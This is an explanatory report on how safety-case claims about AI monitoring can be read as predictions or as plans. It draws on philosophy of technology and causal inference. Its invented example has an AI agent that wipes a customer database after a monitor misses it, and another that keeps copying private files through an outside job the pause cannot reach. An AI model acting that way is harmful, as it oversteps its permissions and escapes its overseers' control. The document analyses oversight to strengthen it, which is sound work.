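# Safety case claims as predictions and as plans

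## What a safety case claims

A safety case is a written argument that uses evidence to show why a particular system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. A developer or operator usually writes one before a major decision, such as whether to build a plant or put a product into service, and a reviewer, often a regulator, judges whether the argument holds. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and it later spread to petrochemicals, railways, aerospace, defence and healthcare. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). By November, the company listed them among the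 processes it had introduced (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

Many statements in a safety case are about safeguards, the technical or organisational measures meant to prevent or limit harm. A reader can take such a statement as a prediction of what will happen once the safeguard is in place, or as a plan to achieve that result, and the two need different support. Philosophers have studied how predicting differs from intending, and safety engineers have studied how evidence supports a claim, mostly without drawing on each other's work. The difference between a prediction and a plan matters at particular points in a safety case's argument, so this report describes the parts of that argument first.

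### Claims and what holds them up

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by a working group of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines a claim as a proposition that its author asserts and that is either true or false. Claims vary widely in scope. *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide from Adelard, the firm that developed one of the two common notations, gives as examples that a system is adequately safe during shutdown and that someone has reviewed the training materials.

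Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest on evidence such as test reports, fault analyses and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects these levels. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it as a rule that links what the author knows or assumes to the claim in question. A developer who has reports but no argument has what SCSC calls "evidence without argument".

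Context fixes what the words of a claim mean and where the claim applies. An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but the safety case does not prove. SCSC gives the example of an engineer who argues that a system is safe because the design eliminates every identified hazard. This argument works only if the engineer has identified all the credible hazards. Attaching an assumption A to a claim G turns the claim into "if A, then G", and under SCSC's rules the assumption also applies to everything that supports G. A safety case can therefore be conditional throughout even if none of its claims contain the word "if".

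### The two notations

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram with the main claim at the top. Notations for these diagrams include Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by Adelard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* (ASEMS Online) treats GSN and claim trees as similar techniques for showing how evidence bears on a top-level claim. The shapes in the right-hand column below follow *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), and the treatment of assumptions follows *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Both papers attempt to write such arguments for AI.

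| Part | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Goal", a rectangle | Oval |
| Argument | "Strategy", a parallelogram | Parallelogram |
| Evidence | "Solution", a circle | Box |
| Context | Separate symbol beside the claim or strategy | Usually text inside the claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Side-claim attached to an argument |

In GSN, arrows with solid heads run from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context and assumptions. The diagram may not contain loops, since a loop would let a claim support itself. A GSN solution points to a document but makes no claim, so SCSC advises authors to put a goal directly above it stating what the document establishes.

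Sources disagree about how much of the reasoning a safety case diagram must show. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, criticize the 2024 AI template for linking the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly to evidence, without an argument in between. Adelard's guide allows this when the approach is straightforward or familiar to the audience, and GSN also lets a goal connect directly to a solution. The template therefore broke no rule of either notation. The criticism is still reasonable, because it is far from obvious why a given set of test results should rule out every novel attack. Using either notation does not supply that reasoning, and SCSC warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

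### Why the top claim concerns an outcome

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, October 2024) is an early statement of what belongs at the top of the diagram for AI. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective must be an outcome, "the system is safe enough", rather than a fact about the product, such as that the design meets a standard, or about the process, such as that the developer ran state-of-the-art tests. The outcome can be quite definite, as in the paper's sample objective, which counts risk as unacceptable if the system has a probability of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people.

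The reason is partly historical. Safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport once meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. A company could follow every rule and still run a dangerous plant. Buhl and colleagues see the same gap in the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which set out how a company will assess and reduce risk. For them, a safety case must show that the company followed its framework and also explain why doing so avoids unacceptable risk.

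SCSC describes a related and common drafting error, which it calls "jumping ahead". An author writes "Interlocks fitted to machinery" at the top of the diagram when the real objective is to show that the risk from a certain hazard has fallen. The reader then never sees an argument that interlocks were a good way to address the hazard. Claims about procedure can still appear lower in the diagram. SCSC's running example, an industrial press, has one branch on hazards and another on compliance with regulations. But SCSC notes that evidence about process supports a claim about the product only indirectly, and that reviewers often find such evidence unconvincing by itself.

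A record can settle whether a team ran its tests, but a top-level claim that a system is safe enough is largely about a period of use that has not yet happened. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines such a claim as saying that if the developer deploys the system to a specific setting, the probability that it causes a catastrophe over a stated window of time is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. This is a conditional statement, and its antecedent, the "if" part, is something the developer can choose to do. The system in this definition includes people as well as software, among them the contractors who review flagged outputs, so a claim that the system is safe already depends on how those people will behave.

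### The monitor and the pause

A company sets an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, to work on a long run. A separate program, the monitor, checks what the agent does. The company's safety case contains this sentence:

> If the monitor flags an unauthorised action by an AI agent, staff will pause the run before harm is done.

The example is invented, but OpenAI has a real system of this kind. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how classifiers watch a model's activity and pass concerns to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. When a violation of a critical security boundary is likely, the responsible teams are "expected to pause the affected activity" unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

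SCSC asks authors to put one claim in each goal and treats several verbs in one goal as a warning sign. The sentence about the monitor has three. Split up and placed under a top claim, it gives this small tree:

```
C1  The agent is safe enough to run in this setting
 |    Context:    which agent, tools and data; what counts as harm
 |    Assumption: nobody has tampered with the monitor's flags
 |
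 +-- C2  The monitor flags the agent's unauthorised actions
 |     Evidence: tests with planted unauthorised actions
 |
 +-- C3  If the monitor flags an unauthorised action,
      |  staff will pause the run before harm is done
      |
      +-- C4  After a flag, staff will pause the run in time
      |     Evidence: duty rota, written orders, records of drills
      |
      +-- C5  If staff pause the run in time, harm is avoided
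            Evidence: trials of the pause control on a test system
```

A full case would need more branches, such as one on harm from actions that the agent has permission to take. It would also need to define "in time". If the phrase means "early enough to prevent harm", C5 is true by definition, so no trial could count against it. SCSC lists "timely" among words that are nearly meaningless until the author defines them in verifiable terms. A context note should therefore set a limit in minutes after the flag, as OpenAI's rule does.

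The sample case in Buhl and colleagues includes an AI assistant similar to the monitor, which flags suspected usage policy violations to a staff member. They list it under scope, as part of the system description, which doesn't cover what happens after the staff member receives the flag. C4 and C5 cover what the staff member then does and whether it helps.

### Three ways to read the sentence

SCSC's guidance on ambiguity covers words with two meanings and sentences whose grammar can be read in two ways. Its example of an ambiguous word is in a requirement that a warning light flash "momentarily", which means briefly to a British engineer and soon to an American one. The word "will" in the sentence about the monitor is ambiguous in a less obvious way, because it can either make a forecast or announce an intention. "Expected", in the report on OpenAI, is similar, since a manager who expects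 staff to pause a run may think they are likely to do it or may be requiring them to.

Read as an unconditional forecast, the sentence means "harm will not occur". Few authors would defend that as a literal translation, but a hurried decision-maker may understand it that way. This reading is close to what the top claim requires, but stronger, because "safe enough" allows a small probability of harm.

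A conditional prediction is a claim that an effect will follow if a condition holds. Read this way, the sentence means that harm will be avoided if the run is paused in time (C5), but not that anyone will pause it.

The sentence can also express an intervention plan, a set of actions that an agent intends to take to bring about an effect. C4 expresses such a plan when the people who run the system say "we will pause it", but an outside auditor who writes the same words about them can only be forecasting what they will do.

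Let F stand for "the monitor raises a flag", P for "staff pause the run in time" and H for "harm occurs". If staff carry out the plan, F → P holds. The conditional prediction is P → not-H. Together they give F → not-H, which is C3. The forecast is not-H without any condition, so the author must also show that runs without a flag are harmless. The author needs C2 and the missing branch on permitted actions to show this.

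One of the goals for SCSC's press is "Press operation will (safely) halt if safety cage tampered with", which SCSC's diagram marks as needing more explanation. Once the mechanism is in place, nobody has to decide to halt the press, so the goal is a conditional prediction about a machine. The September proposals that The Indian Express reported would make AI monitoring more like this by alerting a person on call and automatically pausing the affected run. The company would still need a plan to install the automatic pause and keep it switched on.

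A safety case claim read as a prediction fails in different circumstances from the same claim read as a plan. Suppose the monitor misses an unauthorised command and the agent wipes a customer database. The prediction is false, as it would be if an engineer had wiped the database by mistake, because it rules out harm from any cause. The plan has not failed, because the plan was to pause only after a flag and the monitor raised none. The incident therefore doesn't show whether a pause would have worked.

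Now suppose the monitor catches the command and the person on duty pauses the run well within the limit. But the agent has already started a job on an outside server that the pause control does not reach, so the job keeps copying private files. Staff did what they said they would do. The conditional prediction was wrong, and more drills would not fix the problem. The forecast fails here too, because harm occurred.

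The plan can fail even when no harm occurs. Suppose the monitor raises a flag, the person on duty takes it for another false alarm, and nobody pauses the agent. The agent's command then fails because a password has expired. The forecast of no harm is correct. In classical logic P → not-H is also true, simply because P is false, but nobody has learned what a pause would have achieved. A company that counts only harmful incidents would never notice that its staff had failed to act.

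*Safety case template for frontier AI* uses defeaters to record such possibilities before they happen. A defeater is a statement of why a claim may lack the support its author says it has. In the tree above, the missed command is a defeater for C2, the job on the outside server for C5, and the ignored flag for C4.

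## Scientific predictions and technological rules

In the tree for the monitor, claim C5 is "if staff pause the run in time, no harm follows". It has the form "if A, then B", as do many scientific laws. A manager who accepts C5 is likely to move straight to the instruction "to avoid harm, pause the run" without noticing that this is a further step. Philosophers have argued about that step since the mid-twentieth century because, unlike the law, the instruction depends on a goal.

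### Two statements about a typhoon

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, first published in 1944, the philosopher Karl Popper compared two statements about a typhoon. The first is that a typhoon is coming. Nobody can stop it, but people who hear in time can take shelter. Popper called this kind of prediction a prophecy. The second is that a shelter must be built in a certain way to withstand the typhoon. Popper called this a technological prediction because engineers rely on such statements to get the results they want.

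The statement about the shelter is a prediction, although it sounds more like building advice, because it has a consequence that people can check, namely that a shelter without that construction will give way in the storm. It also comes from theory in the same way as the storm warning. A meteorologist combines the laws of physics with today's air pressures to work out where the storm will go, and an engineer combines them with a wall design and a wind speed to work out whether the wall will stand. Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, quotes Popper's view that explaining, predicting and testing are uses of one theory, and that the choice among them "depends upon our interest". The two cases differ in what people control, since the builder chooses the wall but nobody sets the air pressure.

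Popper also used "prophecy" for the forecasts of historicists, which he rejected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that historicists believe that laws fix the general course of history and that social scientists can therefore forecast it. Popper replied that the growth of knowledge affects events, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only later. Astronomers can forecast far ahead because the solar system is "well-isolated, stationary and recurrent", which no society is. He accepted conditional predictions about people. In his 1957 preface, quoted in naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he allows economists to test a theory by predicting "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions".

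The typhoon warning is therefore a prophecy only in the sense that its audience cannot prevent the event. It is based on evidence, unlike the prophecies that Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, groups with clairvoyance and lucky guesses. Some forecasts are hard to classify. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about a technological singularity on the border between technological prediction and prophecy, because people regard the singularity both as a product of human ingenuity and as a sign of the limits of human reason.

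A column in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* series says that the kind of prediction Popper approved of has the form "if you want A, do B", and that people can test it by doing B and seeing whether A happens. This conflates a prediction with an instruction. The test is of the prediction "if you do B, A will happen", whereas "do B" is an instruction. A trial can show that following the instruction works, but whether anyone should follow it also depends on what they want and on B's drawbacks.

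### From a law to a rule

In *Technology as Applied Science* (1966), the Argentine philosopher Mario Bunge distinguishes a scientific prediction, which states what will happen in given circumstances, from a technological forecast, which states how to influence the circumstances to bring an event about or prevent it. Poser (1998), in *On Structural Differences between Science and Engineering*, quotes Bunge's description of the engineer's aim: to "find out what ought to be done" to cause events, prevent them or change their pace. Bunge's use of "forecast" varies. In *Prediction* (1967), it covers any answer to a question such as "What will happen to x if p is the case?", and Bunge adds that in science such answers are called predictions. Readers therefore need to look for the adjective "technological" to know that he means a forecast about what to do.

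Scientists and engineers also use their predictions differently. A physicist whose prediction fails has a reason to doubt the theory behind it. Poser says that engineers do not make predictions to test theories. They design cars with classical mechanics, even though relativity is the better theory, because classical mechanics is accurate enough for cars. Amara and Salancik similarly say in *Forecasting* that the work of people who study the future differs from scientific prediction in purpose rather than rigour, since they want a model good enough to support a choice.

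In *A Formal Theory of Technology?*, Kornwachs follows Bunge's three steps from a law to a rule. The example in the right-hand column uses the law of the pendulum, by which a pendulum about 99 centimetres long takes two seconds to swing there and back.

| Step | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | If A, then B | If a pendulum is 99 cm long, its swing takes two seconds |
| Pragmatic interpretation | A produces B | Making a pendulum 99 cm long gives it a two-second swing |
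| Rule | To get B, do A | To get a two-second swing, make the pendulum 99 cm long |

"A produces B" adds a direction to the law. A student can use the pendulum equation to calculate the length from the period as easily as the period from the length. But a clockmaker can cut a rod to length and cannot set the period directly, and *Putting Science to Work* (Miller, 2007) suggests that this is why people call the length the cause. "A produces B" is a causal claim and needs its own kind of evidence, but it still describes the world.

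The last step adds someone who wants B. Kornwachs states the full rule as "if B is wanted and A produces B", then try to get B by means of A, and classes it as normative, meaning it concerns what someone should do. Bunge adds the condition that A must be something people can do or prevent. Laws have no such condition. Physicists accept laws about black holes, although nobody can produce their antecedents in a laboratory.

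### The question marks in Bunge's table

A technological rule is an instruction of the form "to get B, do A", and it is good or bad according to whether it works. Kornwachs reports that Bunge gave rules "effectiveness values" in place of truth values. In logic, the conditional "if A, then B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true in the other three cases. The rule is effective if A is done and B occurs, and not effective if A is done and B does not occur. If A is not done, the rule's value is "?", whether or not B occurs.

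| Is A done? | Does B occur? | "If A, then B" | "To get B, do A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | Effective |
| Yes | No | 0 | Not effective |
| No | Yes | 1 | ? |
| No | No | 1 | ? |

The bottom two rows differ because a conditional with a false antecedent counts as true, as it did when staff ignored the monitor's flag. By that convention, "if I take this tablet, my headache will go" is true of everyone who leaves the tablet in the packet, but that doesn't show that the tablet is effective. Kornwachs explains the question marks by saying that people who cannot or will not do A cannot test the rule. A question mark therefore means that the case has given no result, not that the rule partly works.

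Bunge concluded that nobody can work out a rule's effectiveness from the truth values of the conditional. Kornwachs notes that philosophers dispute this, and that some think the question marks reflect only the familiar oddity of the logical conditional. They have a point, because a scientist would not count the bottom two rows, where nobody has done A, as support for a law either. Also, the truth column shows whether a statement is true, while the question marks show that nobody has found out whether the rule works. A fire extinguisher that nobody has used may still be effective. The table is a good reason not to count untested cases as successes, but it does not prove that rules and laws are logically separate, which has to be argued from the goal in the rule.

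A rule can also be effective before anyone understands why it works. People knew that aspirin relieved headaches before anyone could explain how. Poser recalls that researchers at the Max Planck Society's Starnberg institute argued in 1974 that science would come to rely on such rules, because causal explanations had become too expensive and reality too complex. He thinks pharmacology has shown the opposite. Researchers working on AIDS, Parkinson's disease and cancer lacked effective rules and had to study the chemistry of cells to look for them. Poser calls a rule grounded when it has research behind it. The research matters most when someone wants to apply a rule outside the conditions in which it has worked, because past successes give little indication of where the rule will stop working.

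### Whether a rule follows from a law

Bunge's thesis is that nobody can deduce a rule from a law. In its simplest form the argument is short. The rule contains a goal and a recommendation, the law contains neither, and a valid deduction cannot add them. An obvious reply is to supply the goal as an extra premise. Kornwachs tests this reply with deontic logic, the logic of obligation, in which O(B) means that B ought to be the case. The derivation would have to run as follows:

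```
(A → B)  and  O(B)   therefore   O(A)
```

The standard system does not allow this. A traveller who has to get from one city to another can fly, but does not have to, because there are also cars and trains. Poser says that there are normally infinitely many sufficient means to an end. Some of them are unacceptable. A farmer who wants to rid a barn of mice could do so by burning it down, but has no duty to burn it.

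Kornwachs finds three related forms that the logic does allow:

```
(A → not-B)      and  O(B)       therefore   O(not-A)
(not-A → not-B)  and  O(B)       therefore   O(A)
(A → B)          and  O(not-B)   therefore   O(not-A)
```

He calls these the negative versions and concludes from them that people can control nature only by preventing what they do not want. On this view, a machine filters natural processes and generates nothing new. The logic does not support so broad a conclusion, because the middle form ends with an instruction to do A, as when a builder must add a buttress because the shelter will fall without it. All three forms state a necessary condition, something without which the goal cannot be reached, while the form that fails states only a sufficient condition, one way among others of reaching the goal. Popper's technological prediction states a necessary condition, since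 the shelter *must* have a certain construction, so it fits a form that the logic allows.

The difference also affects the other half of Bunge's rule, which, as Kornwachs reports it, is to prevent B by not doing A. Suppose A is deleting the only copy of a file and B is losing the file. Anyone who wants to keep the file must avoid deleting it, as the last of the three forms confirms. But avoiding deletion does not guarantee that the file survives, because the disk may fail. Similarly, removing one cause of an accident is necessary to prevent it, but the accident may still happen through another cause.

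Miller, a former student of Popper's, argues for a gap between laws and rules on different grounds. A law lets people infer an effect from a cause, but an engineer usually starts with the wanted effect and looks for a cause, and logic gives no method for finding one. An engineer could in principle list everything that follows from a theory until a useful conditional turned up, but the list would contain a "suffocating quantity" of useless ones, so somebody has to have a bright idea. For example, Ernest Rutherford helped explain radioactivity in 1902 and proposed the nuclear theory of the atom about a decade later, but in 1933 he still dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine".

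According to Miller, engineers use science mainly to rule ideas out. If a theory implies that doing A would have an unacceptable result, nobody needs to try A. For example, knowing that the common cold is viral is a reason to stop considering antibiotics as a cure. Miller takes this idea from Popper, who wrote that every natural law can be expressed as a prohibition, like the proverb "You can't carry water in a sieve". Popper called this the law's technological form.

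Miller's argument is mostly about invention. He accepts that an engineer who already knows a law linking the desired effect to an achievable cause has solved the problem, at least in principle. People writing safety cases are often in this position, because the safeguard has already been chosen and they only have to justify it. They have a more pressing need to answer Bunge's question of what else, besides the law, has to be true before the recommendation follows.

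### Technical norms

In *The Aim and Structure of Applied Research* (1993), the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto builds on Georg Henrik von Wright's study of "technical norms", which are statements of the form "if you want A and are in situation B, you ought to do X". Niiniluoto holds that these norms can be true or false because they concern a relation between means and ends. For example, "if you want the lift to run during a power cut, you ought to install a generator" is false if a battery would do the job, whether or not anyone wants the lift to run. On this view, research that produces such norms has correct and incorrect answers. BBVA OpenMind's article on Niiniluoto's philosophy, *scientific progress and innovation in niiniluoto philosophy*, describes applied science as combining prediction with prescription.

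Poser says the opposite, that rules are neither true nor false. Comparing two kinds of sentence removes part of the disagreement. "Install a generator" is an instruction, and instructions have no truth value. "If you want the lift to run, you ought to install a generator" states the goal in its "if" clause, so a person can assert it without wanting the lift to run.

The remaining disagreement is about what "ought" means. If it means only "there is no other way", the norm follows from a law about lifts and power supplies, so a conditional rule of this kind can be deduced. Kornwachs rejects that reading as naive, partly because it requires a more complex logic in which some questions have no provable answer. This is a weak reason to deny that engineers' advice can be true, since engineers regularly correct each other's advice by pointing to facts.

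Kornwachs has a better example in the sun. To stop the sun burning out, someone ought to perform some kind of "star technology", and nobody can. A technical norm can be true and still be no use to anyone, so the available means need a premise of their own. A complete derivation of an instruction from a law looks something like this:

1. The operator wants B.
2. In the present situation, B will not happen unless the operator does A.
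3. The operator is able to do A.
4. Doing A does not cost more than B is worth.
5. People who want a result ought to take the steps it requires, if they can take them at an acceptable cost.
6. Therefore the operator ought to do A.

Only the second premise comes from a law, and it also includes facts about the situation. If A is sufficient but not necessary, the second premise becomes "A would bring B about", and the author must add that no other available means is better. Bunge is therefore right that no law alone supports the bare instruction, but Niiniluoto is also right that the conditional norm can be true and that researchers can establish it. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about what to do, since they may differ over the goal, the drawbacks or the alternatives.

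### Exploratory and normative forecasting

Technology forecasters make a similar distinction. In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report from NATO's advisory group on aerospace research, Hetman describes two basic attitudes to the future, which are trying to foresee what will happen and trying to bend the future towards some desirable state. Hetman credits the corresponding labels, "exploratory" and "normative" forecasting, to Erich Jantsch's 1967 review for the OECD. An exploratory forecaster asks where present trends lead, while a normative forecaster starts from a chosen future and asks what people must do to reach it.

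| Source | What will happen? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Prophecy | Technological prediction |
| Bunge | Scientific prediction | Technological forecast |
| Jantsch | Exploratory forecasting | Normative forecasting |

The terms in each column are related but do not mean the same thing. For example, Popper's prophecy is about an event that nobody can prevent, while a scientific prediction in Bunge's sense may be about a machine that people control. Hetman uses "prediction" critically, for an assertion about the future with no stated source or method.

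Suppose a company's staff took 40 minutes on average to respond to a monitor's flag in January and 34 minutes in April. A forecaster makes an exploratory forecast by extending this trend in a straight line, which gives 28 minutes for July and 22 for October. The managers, who want the average down to 10 minutes by October, make a normative forecast by working backwards from that target. They decide that they need a second person on call by September and must hire in June to train this person in time.

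The exploratory forecast fails if the trend breaks. Hetman warns that extrapolation assumes that the structure of the past will continue, which is hard to justify where social behaviour is involved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related point Popper made about history, that a trend, unlike a law, depends on conditions and may vanish when they change. An exploratory forecast therefore has an implicit antecedent, "if the conditions behind the trend persist", which a careful forecaster states. The normative forecast fails if a second person on call would not bring the average down to 10 minutes. It can also make planners rigid and stop them considering alternatives, which Hetman sees as a drawback of planning for a single future.

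A normative forecast can be correct without anyone reaching the goal, because the managers may never hire the second person. This is easy to miss because the claim is called a forecast. Hetman reproduces a list of seven things that a technological forecast may be about. Six range from a new scientific understanding, through a laboratory demonstration, a prototype, first use and wide adoption, to the social consequences. The seventh is that future conditions will *require* a new technical capability, which does not show that people will have it.

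### The law and the rule for pausing a run

Popper and Bunge were not writing about safety cases, but their distinctions apply to the example of the monitor and the pause. C5 plays the part of the law, although it covers one kind of system and is far from a law of nature. Its pragmatic interpretation is that pausing in time prevents harm. The rule is "to prevent harm after a flag, pause the run within the limit". Bunge's table then sorts the possible outcomes of a flag:

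| After a flag | Outcome | C5 as a conditional | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pause in time | No harm | True | Effective |
| Staff pause in time | A job on an outside server causes harm | False | Not effective |
| Nobody pauses | An expired password stops the agent, so no harm | True | ? |
| Nobody pauses | Harm | True | ? |

In a hypothetical year, the monitor raises 40 flags. Staff pause the run in time after 12 of them and ignore the other 28, and no harm follows any of the flags. An author who treats C5 as a logical conditional could report that it held in all 40 cases. But at most the 12 pauses count as evidence for the rule, and even these are weak evidence if the flagged actions would have been harmless anyway.

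More tests of the pause control could strengthen C5, but they would not be enough to justify a standing order to pause. Under C5, pausing is sufficient to avoid harm, but a strict derivation of the order requires that pausing also be necessary, so that harm will follow unless staff pause the run. The expired password shows that this is false for some flags. The order therefore has to be justified as a decision under uncertainty. The person on duty often cannot tell in time which flags are harmless, and an unnecessary pause is usually less serious than the harm a pause might prevent. OpenAI's exemption for alarms that staff can quickly show to be false limits the disruption from unnecessary pauses. A reviewer could accept C5 and still object to the order, perhaps because withdrawing the agent's passwords would stop it just as well and interrupt less work.

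Justifying the rule also does not establish C4, the claim that staff *will* pause the run in time after a flag, because people can ignore good instructions. Of the evidence listed under C4, the written orders show that the company has adopted the rule, and the drills show how often staff follow it when they know or suspect they are being tested.

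## Predictions about what an intervention will do

Bunge's derivation of a rule from a law depends on the claim that A produces B. A company can have years of records in which B usually accompanies A and still have no good reason to believe this claim. Suppose deployments with a safety measure have fewer incidents than deployments without it. An insurer can use this to set prices, because it only needs to know which customers are likely to have an incident. A regulator considering whether to require the measure needs to know how it would affect developers who do not use it now, and the records may be misleading about that.

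### Seeing and doing

*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) uses a garden sprinkler to explain the difference between observing and intervening. The season affects how often it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. Someone who turns the sprinkler on can infer neither, because the season did not cause it to be on.

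The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for this. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens to have the value x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y would have if something set X to x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* quotes Pearl's account of what "do" means. It frees X from whatever normally determines it, gives X the chosen value and leaves every other mechanism undisturbed. On a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this amounts to deleting the arrows into X and keeping the arrows out of it. For the sprinkler, one factor drops out of the calculation:

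```
Before:             P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season)
                              × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

do(sprinkler = on): P(season) × P(rain | season)
                              × P(wet | rain, sprinkler = on)
```

An observer who finds the sprinkler on uses the full product of conditional probabilities to revise the probability of each season, but a person who turned it on leaves those probabilities unchanged.

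### A measure that does nothing

In an invented example, developers run 1,000 deployments of a product. Careful developers run 500 of them and have incidents in 2% of those. Careless developers run the other 500 and have incidents in 10%. The careful developers use a safety measure in 400 of their deployments, and the careless ones use it in 100. The measure has no effect.

| Developers | Deployments with the measure | Incidents | Deployments without it | Incidents |
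|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 400 | 8 | 100 | 2 |
| Careless | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| All | 500 | 18 (3.6%) | 500 | 42 (8.4%) |

The incident rate without the measure is more than twice the rate with it. But if a regulator required everyone to use the measure, the careful developers would still have 10 incidents and the careless ones 50, or 6% overall. The overall rate would also be 6% if no one used it.

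The observed rate and the rate under intervention both average the incident rates of the two groups of developers, but they weight the groups differently. With z standing for the type of developer, the formulas are:

```
P(incident | measure)     = Σz P(incident | measure, z) × P(z | measure)
                          = 2% × 0.8 + 10% × 0.2  =  3.6%

P(incident | do(measure)) = Σz P(incident | measure, z) × P(z)
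                          = 2% × 0.5 + 10% × 0.5  =  6%
```

The second is the adjustment formula. The observed rate gives careful developers a weight of 80%, their share of the deployments that use the measure. The adjustment formula gives them 50%, their share of all deployments, because when everyone has to use the measure, careful developers are no more likely to use it than others.

If the regulator makes the measure compulsory, the incident rate among users rises from 3.6% to 6% as the careless developers join them. An official who tracks only the users would conclude that the measure had stopped working, although it never worked. Comparing users with non-users is also misleading when a measure does work. If the measure halved the incident rate of any developer who used it, users would have incidents in 1.8% of deployments and non-users in 8.4%, which looks like a cut of nearly four-fifths.

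The adjustment formula gives the right answer only if z blocks every back-door path, meaning every route that links the measure to incidents through something that influences who uses the measure. According to *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), once z blocks all these paths, "doing" X is the same as "seeing" X. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* states that measuring all the direct causes of X is sufficient. For the safety measure, this means knowing everything that leads developers to adopt it.

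However, nobody records which developers are careful, and *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) notes that the back-door method fails when an unobserved factor influences both the measure and the outcome. Pearl's front-door criterion covers some of these cases by using an intermediate step through which the measure has its whole effect, but its conditions are strict. Collecting more such records does not help, since the observed rates would still be 3.6% and 8.4% with a million deployments. An experimenter can avoid the problem by assigning the measure with a coin toss, because the result does not depend on how careful the developer is.

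### Stability under intervention

The philosopher James Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that a generalisation can explain something only if it is invariant, which means that it stays stable under certain interventions. A barometer reading helps predict whether a storm is coming, because air pressure affects both. But the pattern breaks if someone moves the needle by hand, so the reading does not cause the storm.

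Woodward (2000) describes an intervention as an idealised experiment that changes X so that any change in Y comes entirely from the change in X. This is stricter than setting X to a chosen state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for an intervention, and a trial of an AI monitor could violate any of them.

| Condition on the intervention | How a trial of a monitor could break it |
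|---|---|
| It alone determines whether the measure is in place | Some teams in the group without a monitor install their own |
| It affects the outcome only through the measure | Engineers who hear about the trial check the agent's commands more carefully |
| It does not come from anything that affects the outcome in another way | Managers give the monitor to the teams with the best safety records |
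| It leaves the other causes of the outcome as they were | The company hires more on-call staff in the same week |

A deliberate choice is therefore not always an intervention in this sense. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if a free agent could effectively bring about B by bringing about A. The encyclopedia's counterexample is an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and then freely chooses to set the barometer needle to match. The needle's position still correlates with storms but doesn't cause them. Likewise, if a manager freely decides to install the monitor on the runs that look safest, the low incident rate on those runs is not evidence that the monitor works.

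Invariance comes in degrees, and Woodward allows a generalisation to hold within one domain and have exceptions outside it. Whether a relation holds can also depend on background conditions. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* gives the example of a racist society in which a woman's genes affect whether she learns to read. An intervention on her genes would change her literacy, so the relation is causal, but it would disappear if the racism did. Similarly, a pause control may work only for jobs on the company's own servers. An author who has tested it only there has evidence of a causal relation, but not of how far that relation extends.

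### When a policy changes the regularity

The do-operator changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone. Real policies often change other mechanisms too, because people notice a policy and change what they do. The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticized the statistical models that economists were using to advise governments on these grounds. He accepted that the models forecast well over a few quarters, but argued that this was no reason to trust their predictions of a new policy's effects.

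One of his examples is the Phillips curve, a pattern in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. In Lucas's model, sellers know the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When prices rise by more than sellers expected, they mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for what they sell, and produce more. Output therefore depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected. With invented numbers, the relation might be:

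```
output above trend (%) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)
```

Suppose that inflation has averaged 2% for years and that everyone expects 2%. In years when it happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above trend, and in years when it is zero, output is 1% below. An economist who plots these years finds a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If a government uses the plot to justify holding inflation at 4%, it gets the extra output only until people come to expect 4%. After that, output returns to trend and inflation stays at 4%.

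This failure differs from the one in the 1,000 deployments, where the measure never had any effect. In Lucas's model, surprise inflation does raise output, so a one-year experiment would have found an effect. The effect disappears when the government makes the inflation permanent, because people come to expect it. A relation can therefore hold under a single intervention and still fail under a standing policy.

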